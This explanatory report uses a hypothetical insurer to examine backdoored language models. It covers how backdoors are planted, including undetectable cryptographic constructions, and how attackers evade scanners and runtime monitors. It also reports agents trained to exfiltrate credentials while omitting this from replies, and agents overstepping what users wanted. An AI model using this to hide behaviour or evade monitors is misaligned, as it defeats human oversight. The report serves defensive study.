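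Bulut cites a study in which two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, looked for edits of this kind in models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each could inspect the weights and run the models. Astra flagged 73 percent of 114 edited models and Claude flagged 56 percent. Of 103 unedited models, Astra flagged one and Claude two. But Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so a company that deployed only models Astra had judged unedited would not have deployed any of them.

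## What a clean backdoor test proves

Suppose Marlow runs every test it can on Heron-Claims and finds no backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no test, however good, can certify that there is no backdoor. Their strongest proofs do not cover a model like Heron-Claims, so Marlow still has to work out how much a clean result should reassure it.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

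The garage backdoor is easy to confirm once somebody thinks of typing the garage's name. A more careful attacker could make the model check a digital signature instead. If every claim letter carries a long reference number, the backdoored model could approve any claim whose number is a valid signature of the rest of the letter, and otherwise decide as a clean model would. The model contains only the public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to produce one. The attacker keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign letters for paying customers.

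Marlow could test this model for years without entering a number that is a valid signature. At a common level of security, forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A guided search would not help, because the model responds to a nearly valid signature as it does to any other wrong number. Even if Marlow caught one fraudulent letter, it could not use it to forge another, because the signature is valid only for that letter.

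The general argument that no test can certify a model goes like this:

1. A certificate requires a test that rejects every backdoored model and accepts clean ones.
2. The test has to finish in a reasonable time.
3. Some backdoored models look the same as clean ones to every test that finishes in a reasonable time.
4. An attacker can make such a model and supply it to the buyer.
5. Any practical test therefore accepts some backdoored models or rejects the clean ones that look the same.

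The requirements for a certificate are hard to dispute. The argument depends on whether there are backdoored models that the tester can't distinguish from clean ones, given what the tester can see, and on whether a particular attacker can make one.

### What the theorems cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves results for black-box testers, who can only send inputs and read the answers, and white-box testers, who also have all the weights.

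Their black-box theorem uses the signature design and applies to any classifier. It assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even a tester with the weights cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, but inspecting the weights may reveal the signature check. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the check easy to discover this way.

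The white-box theorems cover much simpler models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes an input x through a layer of random cosine functions and trains only the final step:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Training sets the weights wᵢ, while the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random. The attacker chooses a secret change k and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 3.6) is −0.81. Since every term in the sum changes sign, a refusal becomes an approval.

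Anyone who could distinguish these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker uses the agreed training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers. A signed training record could therefore be correct about all the code and data and still describe a backdoored model, unless someone had also certified the source of randomness.

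Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries, which shows that the attack needs no specialised software. Their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored and clean models, but this is weak evidence of undetectability because a better test might find one.

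The backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider without the key can efficiently outperform the attacker who has it.

Their own construction gives the key holder a real advantage and works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences. The attacker plants a vector z so that x and x + z produce almost the same output for every input x. This lets the attacker pass off one input as another, which is different from choosing the model's answer.

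The undetectability proof needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Such a tester could find z by trying every possibility, but this would not show that anyone had planted it, because honest random tables have similar vectors too. The tester's best possible advantage is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or about 0.1 when 10,000 inputs are compressed to 100. Bogdanov and colleagues use lattice assumptions only to prove that nobody except the person who planted the backdoor can find such a vector efficiently.

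*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) tests the models closest to those in ordinary use. Its method adds a backdoor signal to the final layers of a trained image classifier and hides it under random noise. Finding the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves few coordinates. On one standard image set, the backdoor worked 93.5 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the architecture. Across all the paper's tests, three existing detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to judging 56 percent of models correctly when half are backdoored.

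The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the same noise but no signal. Eggen and colleagues object that such copies do not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must accept it. That argument is reasonable for a detector that can judge only behaviour. But a buyer can refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights, even a harmless one, and the theorem does not show that the noise is hard to notice.

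*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to arbitrary training methods, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their finished models, scrambling them so that their workings are unreadable. The kind of obfuscation it uses is far too slow for practical use. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues made a backdoor by building cryptographic functions directly into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient search can trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction does not fully hide its presence.

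| Result | What the tester may use | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature design | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None |
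| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Sparse PCA is hard |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Weights | Models that honest developers also obfuscate | Secure obfuscation exists |

### Backdoors that a model has to learn

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Someone who only slips doctored letters into Tessel's data controls neither, and has to rely on the model learning the backdoor from examples during Tessel's training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this reliance limits what the attacker can hide.

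Suppose the attacker has a rule for which letters should trigger the backdoor, and labels the training letters by that rule. If the attack works, the trained model misbehaves on new letters that fit the rule and behaves normally on the rest. Its behavior then shows whether a letter fits the rule, so training has learned the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled letters could run the same training and get an equally accurate copy. So poisoned labels can't install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples, including the secret-key checks that cryptographers design to be unlearnable.

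Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512.

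With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. On the hard rule, both did no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

The theorem concerns recovering the trigger rule from representative examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. It does not address detecting that a backdoor exists, so it does not help Marlow find the first letter containing a trigger. If investigators had collected enough fraudulent claims, Marlow could train a model to recognise the trigger and screen new letters, but it has no such examples until some fraud is discovered.

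Kaneko also tried to produce the examples by trigger inversion, for backdoors that required several strings to appear together. This worked with up to eight strings, using at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also used the harmful output, which Marlow would not know in advance.

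Marlow's risk depends on the attacker. If an outsider poisoned Tessel's data, no known cryptographic barrier prevents Marlow from recovering the trigger rule, but finding examples may be very hard. If Tessel or qmill built the backdoor directly into the weights, Kaneko's theorem does not apply, and a signature check in the backdoor could defeat every search for a trigger. None of the white-box theorems in the table covers an ordinary language model such as Heron-8B, so they neither rule out weight tests for such a model nor show that those tests work.

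### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without detecting them. More training on clean data, the obvious method, is unreliable. When Khilar tested 17 small language models, the backdoors still worked 99 percent of the time after one pass through clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that standard gradient training does not change. A buyer might notice that training has no effect, but would still have the backdoor.

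Averaging a model's answers over several copies of an input, each with random noise added, cancels a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and a buyer who adds too much noise makes the model's answers to ordinary inputs worse.

A better-founded approach is to avoid asking the model the question the attacker expects. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that does arithmetic but gets a random 15 percent of questions wrong. Suppose the program keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and 7 + 5 is one of the questions it gets wrong. The user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67 in this arithmetic. The user then asks for 45 + 67 and gets 12, the correct answer to 7 + 5.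 All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the majority answer, which will be right almost every time.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or simple logical rules such as a shallow decision tree. The methods require no assumptions about the suspect model and no access to its weights. But Marlow cannot use them yet, because nobody knows how to decide whether to pay one claim by combining the model's answers on several random claims.

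Marlow could protect itself more crudely by replacing every garage's name with a neutral code before the model reads the letter. This would disable the garage backdoor even if nobody knew it existed. But it would not stop a trigger in wording the model needs to read.

### From a test result to the odds

Without a certificate, Marlow can still ask how much a test result changes the probability of a backdoor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored. Microsoft's scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed output, a detection rate of 88 percent. Assume for now that it wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, it would sort them roughly as follows:

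| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models are backdoored, or about 8 percent. Among the models that pass, about 1 in 8,100 is backdoored. The general formula for a clean result is:

odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

Here the last factor is about one eighth, so a clean result from this scanner divides the odds of a backdoor by about eight, whatever the starting odds. If 1 in 100 models were backdoored, about 1 in 800 of those that passed would be backdoored, as would 47 percent of those flagged. The true starting rate is unknown. Ali and Case's figure of one malicious upload in 2,600 is for files that run harmful code, not backdoors in weights.

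A second test with the same error rates would reduce the odds by another factor of eight, to about 1 in 66,000, if its misses were independent of the first test's. It would add nothing if both tests missed the same models, which is likely when they rely on the same sign, such as a fixed trigger string.

The assumed false positive rate matters too. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹³, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 21 percent. Any rate up to about 21 percent is therefore compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is no higher than 1 percent, they would have needed 299 clean models without a false alarm.

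At a false positive rate of 21 percent, only about 0.4 percent of flagged models would be backdoored, so a security team would have to investigate about 235 flagged models to find each one. The chance that a model with a clean result is backdoored would change much less, from 1 in 8,100 to about 1 in 6,500.

The detection rate is also uncertain. By the same kind of calculation, 36 successes in 41 are compatible with a true rate as low as 76 percent. At that rate, 1 in 4,100 of the passing models would be backdoored. These limits assume that the test models are independent samples of the backdoors a buyer might meet. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of the 41 themselves and gave them all the same behaviour, so the limits understate the uncertainty.

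### Attackers who know the test

A more basic problem is that attackers choose their backdoors. A detection rate is an average over the collection it was measured on, but somebody who wants to reach Marlow's server will look for a backdoor that the test misses.

If the scanner is public, an attacker can evade it without any special skill by training several versions of a backdoored model, scanning them all and uploading one that passes. With a detection rate of 88 percent, and if each version has an independent chance of passing, this takes about eight attempts on average. Twenty attempts would produce at least one passing version 92 percent of the time. The scanner's detection rate on a researcher's collection would not change, but it would catch almost none of this attacker's uploads.

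A more capable attacker can add the test's score to the training objective, as Khilar did without making the backdoor less reliable. A model has billions of weights and many ways to produce the same behaviour, so training can often find weights that keep the backdoor and also pass the test. The tester has to choose the warning signs in advance, so the attacker can study them before choosing the weights.

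The effect on the odds depends on how many attackers take the trouble. With 1 in 1,000 models backdoored and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the results would be:

| Attackers who evade the test | Effective detection rate | Flagged models that are backdoored | Passing models that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| Half | 44% | 4% | 1 in 1,800 |
| All | 0% | 0% | 1 in 990 |

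In the last row, a clean result is very slightly bad news, because the test removes some clean models and no backdoored ones.

A hub can make evasion harder by keeping some of its tests secret, as the TrojAI testers did with their final set of models. But if it immediately tells uploaders whether a model has passed, an attacker can learn about the secret tests by submitting many versions. The hub should limit how many times uploaders can submit and how much detail it gives in the results.

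Tests are also harder to evade when they measure the harm itself. In Marlow's test with garage names, a backdoor triggered by the name alone either shows up in the results or doesn't work. The attacker can add a second condition, such as an unusual phrase in the letter, but then every fraudulent claim has to include that phrase. Marlow's investigators could look for it after the first suspicious payment.

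## Monitoring a model in use

Once Heron-Claims starts sorting real claims, Marlow can monitor what it does. Monitoring supports the conclusion that somebody will notice harmful behaviour when it occurs. Unlike a tester looking for a backdoor before deployment, a monitor doesn't have to guess the trigger or come close to it, because an attacker who wants the harm to happen has to supply the trigger. When a letter naming the garage arrives, Marlow has a chance to notice its effects.

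The disadvantage is that the first letter containing the trigger is also the first attempted fraud. A monitor that checks the letter or the model's internal activity can raise an alarm before the model answers. One that checks decisions can still stop the payment if Marlow holds payments for a day. One that looks for patterns over several months will find the fraud only after Marlow has paid.

### Scanning the input

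Companies already use scanners to check the text that reaches a model for attacks. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that generate both text and images, then tested whether four such scanners would notice the triggers. Some triggers were ordinary words, such as "cool" or "tasty", placed where they suited the prompt. Another replaced every Latin o with the Greek omicron, which looks the same but has a different character code. Each scanner received 100 clean prompts and 100 prompts with each type of trigger.

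Two of the scanners look for prompt injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and flagged almost nothing. A third looks for invisible characters and missed the omicron, which is a legitimate visible letter. The fourth, a gibberish detector, flagged 70 percent of the prompts with omicrons, apparently because the substitutions made the text look slightly nonsensical. It flagged only 4 to 6 percent of the prompts with trigger words and none of the clean ones.

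A specific rule would do better against lookalike characters. Words that mix Latin and Greek characters are rare in insurance letters, and a short program can find them all. No such rule exists for ordinary words. Naming the garage is normal in a claim letter, so a scanner that reads only the text has no basis for flagging it.

### Probing the model's activations

A trigger that looks harmless in the text may still have a visible effect on the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. In April 2024, Anthropic described a probe for the backdoored models from its *Sleeper Agents* experiments. It works as follows:

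1. The tester gives the model two short texts in which somebody asks an AI whether it is helpful. The answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. The tester records the activations at the last token of each text, in a layer near the middle of the model.
3. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives a list of numbers d, called a direction.
4. For each new prompt, the probe takes the activations h from the same layer and calculates the score h·d, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A high score raises an alarm.

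This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. If "yes" gives (2, 5) and "no" gives (6, 4), then d is (4, −1). A prompt with activations (7, 3) scores 25, and one with (1, 5) scores −1.

Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. Yet the probe separated triggered prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on the model with the insecure-code backdoor. Because the probe reads only the prompt, it could stop the model before any code is written.

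Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUC of 0.953. The trigger had evidently changed this model's activations so much that a random direction could reveal it by chance. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoor.

Similar probes worked less well on a different kind of backdoor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built probes from pairs of contrasting sentences for a model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The probes could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

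The garage backdoor may be even harder to detect. The doctored letters taught Heron-Claims that this garage's claims are valid, so the model may process them like any other valid claim, with no internal sign of danger for a probe to find. Developers can also train a model in ways that weaken activation monitors.

### Watching what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method needs no examples of dangerous text. Like Khilar's, it starts from the tables of differences ΔW between the fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then breaks each table into a sum:

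ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and σᵢ is the size of that change. The method keeps the 20 directions with the largest changes from each of two tables per layer. While the model handles normal prompts, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags a later prompt if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

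The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. Suppose it has processed n − 1 normal prompts. The next normal prompt is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest or the highest value in a given direction, so the chance that it falls outside the previous range is 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. In a model with 32 layers, the method uses 1,160 directions across 29 layers, so the upper limit after 50,000 prompts is about 4.6 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan measured only 0.2 to 0.7 percent, probably in part because one unusual prompt tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

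The tests covered nine combinations of trigger and training method, all designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered prompts before the model began its answer. In the ninth, it flagged 27 percent before the answer began and 67 percent by the end of the answer.

Zhong and Raghunathan blame the poor result on trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the normal conversations used to set the ranges. But when they trained another model with invented words such as "BADMAGIC", the figures rose only to 53 and 70 percent, so common words are probably not the whole explanation.

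Marlow has the weights of both Heron-8B and Tessel's original, so it could calculate the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan ran their models at 16-bit precision, so Marlow would have to check that the method also works on its four-bit copy. It should also split its claims by region, as with the anchor model, so that it doesn't use the garage's letters to set the ranges.

The monitor also widens its range after each alert to include the new value, so it might flag the garage's first letter but not the second. Marlow should freeze the ranges until somebody has investigated the alert.

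Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade it by shuffling the model's hidden units. But the shuffling would make the overall difference between the models suspiciously large, which Marlow could check for.

### Looking for a feature that detects the trigger

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from tens of thousands. If one feature becomes active only when the trigger is present, a monitor can track only that feature.

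*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that contain a harmless backdoor. A certain three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them switch to German. The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with samples of training text, which helps rule out features that respond to any request for French.

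Each feature's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of its alarms that are correct and R is the share of triggered prompts it detects. In the larger model, the best features scored at or near the maximum of 1.

A feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the backdoor. One feature in the model's attention mechanism detected the trigger with a perfect F1 score, but removing the features selected there did not reduce the switch to French. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82 to 3 percent. An operator can raise an alarm using a feature that only detects the trigger, but would need features that control the backdoor to suppress it and keep using the model.

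The researchers also trained autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, as a company that did not know the trigger would have to. In one layer, the best F1 scores were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. In a later layer, the best French score was only 0.17.

Even these figures overstate what Marlow could achieve, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose the best features. Without such prompts, Marlow could not tell which of tens of thousands of features to watch. If Marlow knew the exact trigger phrase, searching for it in the text would be simpler than monitoring features.

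### Checking the output

The simplest kind of output monitoring is a drift check, which compares a model's average behaviour with an earlier period or with a clean model. This check can miss backdoors because they barely affect averages. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored and clean models four public tests of safety and factual accuracy, and the scores did not distinguish the two groups. The larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one on a truthfulness test, and the backdoored models did better than the clean ones on a safety test.

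Marlow's own statistics have the same weakness. Suppose Marlow processes 30,000 claims a month, ten from each of 3,000 garages, and approves 70 percent. If the backdoor gets all ten of one garage's claims approved, instead of the usual seven, the overall approval rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.26 points.

Tracking each garage separately can help, but it takes months. An honest garage has a 2.8 percent chance (0.7¹⁰) of getting ten approvals in a row, so about 85 honest garages would match the dishonest garage's record in any month. After three months, the dishonest garage would have 30 approvals in a row. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 44,000, so it would stand out among 3,000 garages, but Marlow would already have paid all 30 claims. Real garages also differ in how many valid claims they submit, which makes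 them harder to compare. Drift checks are better at catching changes that affect every answer, such as a replaced model file or a provider switching models.

A second model can catch the first fraudulent claim. Marlow could run each letter through a model from outside the Heron family and have a person review any claim on which the two models differ. The main drawback is that models also differ when neither has been tampered with. If the two models differed on 5 percent of claims, Marlow's staff would have 1,500 extra claims to review each month.

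Another method, BEAT, adds the incoming prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the suspect model stops refusing. Zhong and Raghunathan tried BEAT on five backdoored models at a false positive rate of 2 percent. It caught between 0.3 and 32 percent of triggered prompts, while their own monitor caught about 99 to 100 percent. BEAT's developers had measured false positives on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a wide range of real conversations, including some with attempts to bypass the model's safety training, which are hard to distinguish from planted triggers. BEAT would not help Marlow, because the garage backdoor does not affect refusals.

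### Reviewing actions before they happen

Some models work as agents and can request tool calls, such as opening a file, running a command or making a payment. The surrounding software carries out these calls, so it can hold each one for review. Review is useful because an agent's written reply may leave out what the agent did. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to do their normal work but also upload the user's credentials when a trigger was present. With standard settings, none of the replies mentioned the upload.

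Their monitor has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads the tool call alone and rates it safe, warning or critical. A language model then judges the critical calls by reading the conversation and deciding whether the user's request justifies them. The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 calls:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
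|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge overruled the classifier on two malicious calls, so a weak second stage can make detection worse.

The perfect scores are weak evidence that the classifier would catch other attacks, because every malicious call was the same upload command in a different conversation. The classifier caught that command without having seen it in training, but the upload address contained "exfil", short for exfiltration, and a real attacker would choose a less revealing name.

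Pallakonda and colleagues also found that raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, can provoke the malicious call before deployment. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored models made the call on 2 to 4 percent of ordinary prompts, while clean models never made it in 12,000 attempts. A tester does not need to know the trigger but must be able to recognise the harmful call. The researchers recognised it by its exact text and have not tested whether their classifier could recognise other harmful calls.

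Network monitoring is simpler for a model with a narrow task. Heron-Claims does not need to contact outside computers, so Marlow can block all outgoing connections from its server and investigate any attempt to make one. As Matsuoka points out, a model without network access cannot send data out on its own, whatever its weights contain.

An agent that needs the internet is harder to supervise because an attacker could send data through a service the agent is allowed to use. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how the company Gusto routes its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts tools. The account is a customer story, so it illustrates the design but does not measure how well it works.

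The garage backdoor needs no outside connection because all it does is approve a claim. Marlow can review these approvals too, for example by requiring a person to approve large payments or payments to a garage whose monthly total rises sharply.

### Evidence from systems in production

Most of these figures come from backdoors that researchers planted in their own models. The best production data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and concern a different kind of harm. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests and that many stopped paying close attention. Anthropic therefore built a reviewer that can approve or block actions in the user's place.

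The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision to approve an action. It also does not receive the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first stage favors blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

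Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the calls, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. However, the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 1.8 to 5.7 percent in a test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

The most realistic test used 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The full system missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

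Reviews of this kind are now routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made the reviewer the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, after internal tests and attacks by outside testers.

The 52 actions came from agents that were too eager to help, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate for backdoors. There are few real cases to measure against. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a scenario in which a dormant instruction reaches many agents and later makes them destroy data together. Researchers had demonstrated the separate parts, but Matsuoka found no documented case of the whole sequence.

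### How many alerts people can handle

A monitor with a 1 percent false positive rate raises 10,000 false alerts a day on a million requests. If ten of those requests were real attacks and the monitor caught them all, about one alert in 1,000 would be genuine. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can handle 96 in an eight-hour day. At the published rates, a million requests would need the following staff:

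| Monitor | False positive rate | False alerts a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues, classifier alone | 16.35% | 163,500 | 1,703 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, with Qwen3.5-2B | 1.73% | 17,300 | 180 |
| Illustrative monitor | 1% | 10,000 | 104 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 0.4% | 4,000 | 42 |

The rates come from different kinds of traffic, so the table shows the scale of the work and does not rank the monitors.

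Claude Code avoids most of this work by handling alerts automatically. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. This works for programming, where an agent can often reach the same result another way, but Marlow cannot ask a model to keep trying until it reaches a different decision on a claim.

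Marlow's load is much smaller. At 1,000 claims a day, a 1 percent false positive rate means ten false alerts a day, which is less than an hour's work. Over a month, there would be about 300 false alerts among 3,000 garages, so most garages would have none. If the monitor caught nine of the ten letters from the fraudulent garage, nine alerts would be for the same business. Grouping alerts by garage would make that pattern obvious, although an honest garage with an unusual standard letter could produce a similar cluster.

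An alert also does not identify its cause. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory file and an instruction hidden in a document can all produce the same record of tool calls, but each needs a different remedy. Marlow should therefore save, with each alert, the full input and the hashes of the model, adapter and template running at the time.

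## Checking which model a hosted service runs

Suppose Marlow stops maintaining its own server and pays a hosting company, Pellon, to run Heron-Claims. Marlow now sends each letter over the internet and receives only text. It has no file to hash, so the inventory entry depends entirely on what Pellon tells it. Marlow needs evidence that the replies come from Tessel's weights.

Pellon could save money in ways that Marlow would struggle to notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the realistic ones, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights with fewer bits, dropping the start of long inputs and reusing an old answer to a similar request. A provider may also update a model without telling its customers.

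### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a standard statistical one: do two sets of replies come from the same distribution? Marlow could run their test as follows:

1. It sends 25 prompts to Pellon, ten times each, and does the same with its own copy of Tessel's weights.
2. It compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and records the share of positions at which they have the same character.
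3. It calculates a distance: the average match within the first set, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between the sets.
4. It shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time.

If replies match at 60 percent of positions within each set but at only 44 percent between the sets, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − (2 × 0.44) = 0.32. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of at least 0.32, chance would produce a distance that large about 0.8 percent of the time.

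In simulations with a false positive rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against changes such as quantization and watermarking. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The test cannot show whether a cheaper model, a fine-tune or a software fault caused the difference.

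An auditor doesn't have a closed model's weights, so has to use the developer's own service as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) for "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to closed models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers and tested three. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of medical questions correctly through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks are probabilistic, so even a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof.

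### Honest differences

Honest providers also change a model's replies by choosing different temperatures, adding their own instructions or penalising repeated words, usually without documenting it. Replies depend on rounding too, which varies with the hardware and software and can vary with the other customers' requests that the server is processing at the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different replies.

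*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for such differences. It runs each reply through the claimed model and measures how surprising the text is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A legitimate change of settings shifts the scores of all replies together, whereas occasionally substituting another model adds a few very unusual replies. The test therefore finds the temperature that best centres the scores on zero, then counts the replies with a z-score above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

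API-TAIL's false positive rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 honest endpoints. The researchers then simulated cheating by replacing some replies with ones from other models. With 200 requests and a tenth of the replies substituted, API-TAIL's detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated for the same honest configurations, detected nothing at that level of substitution. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, API-TAIL raised an alarm only 7 percent of the time, even with a quarter of the replies substituted.

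### Providers that recognise the test

A provider can pass any of these audits by sending the auditor's requests to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways to evade detection, along with randomly mixing replies from two models. Gao and colleagues' main test would be easy to spot because it repeatedly sends the same 25 requests to continue a paragraph.

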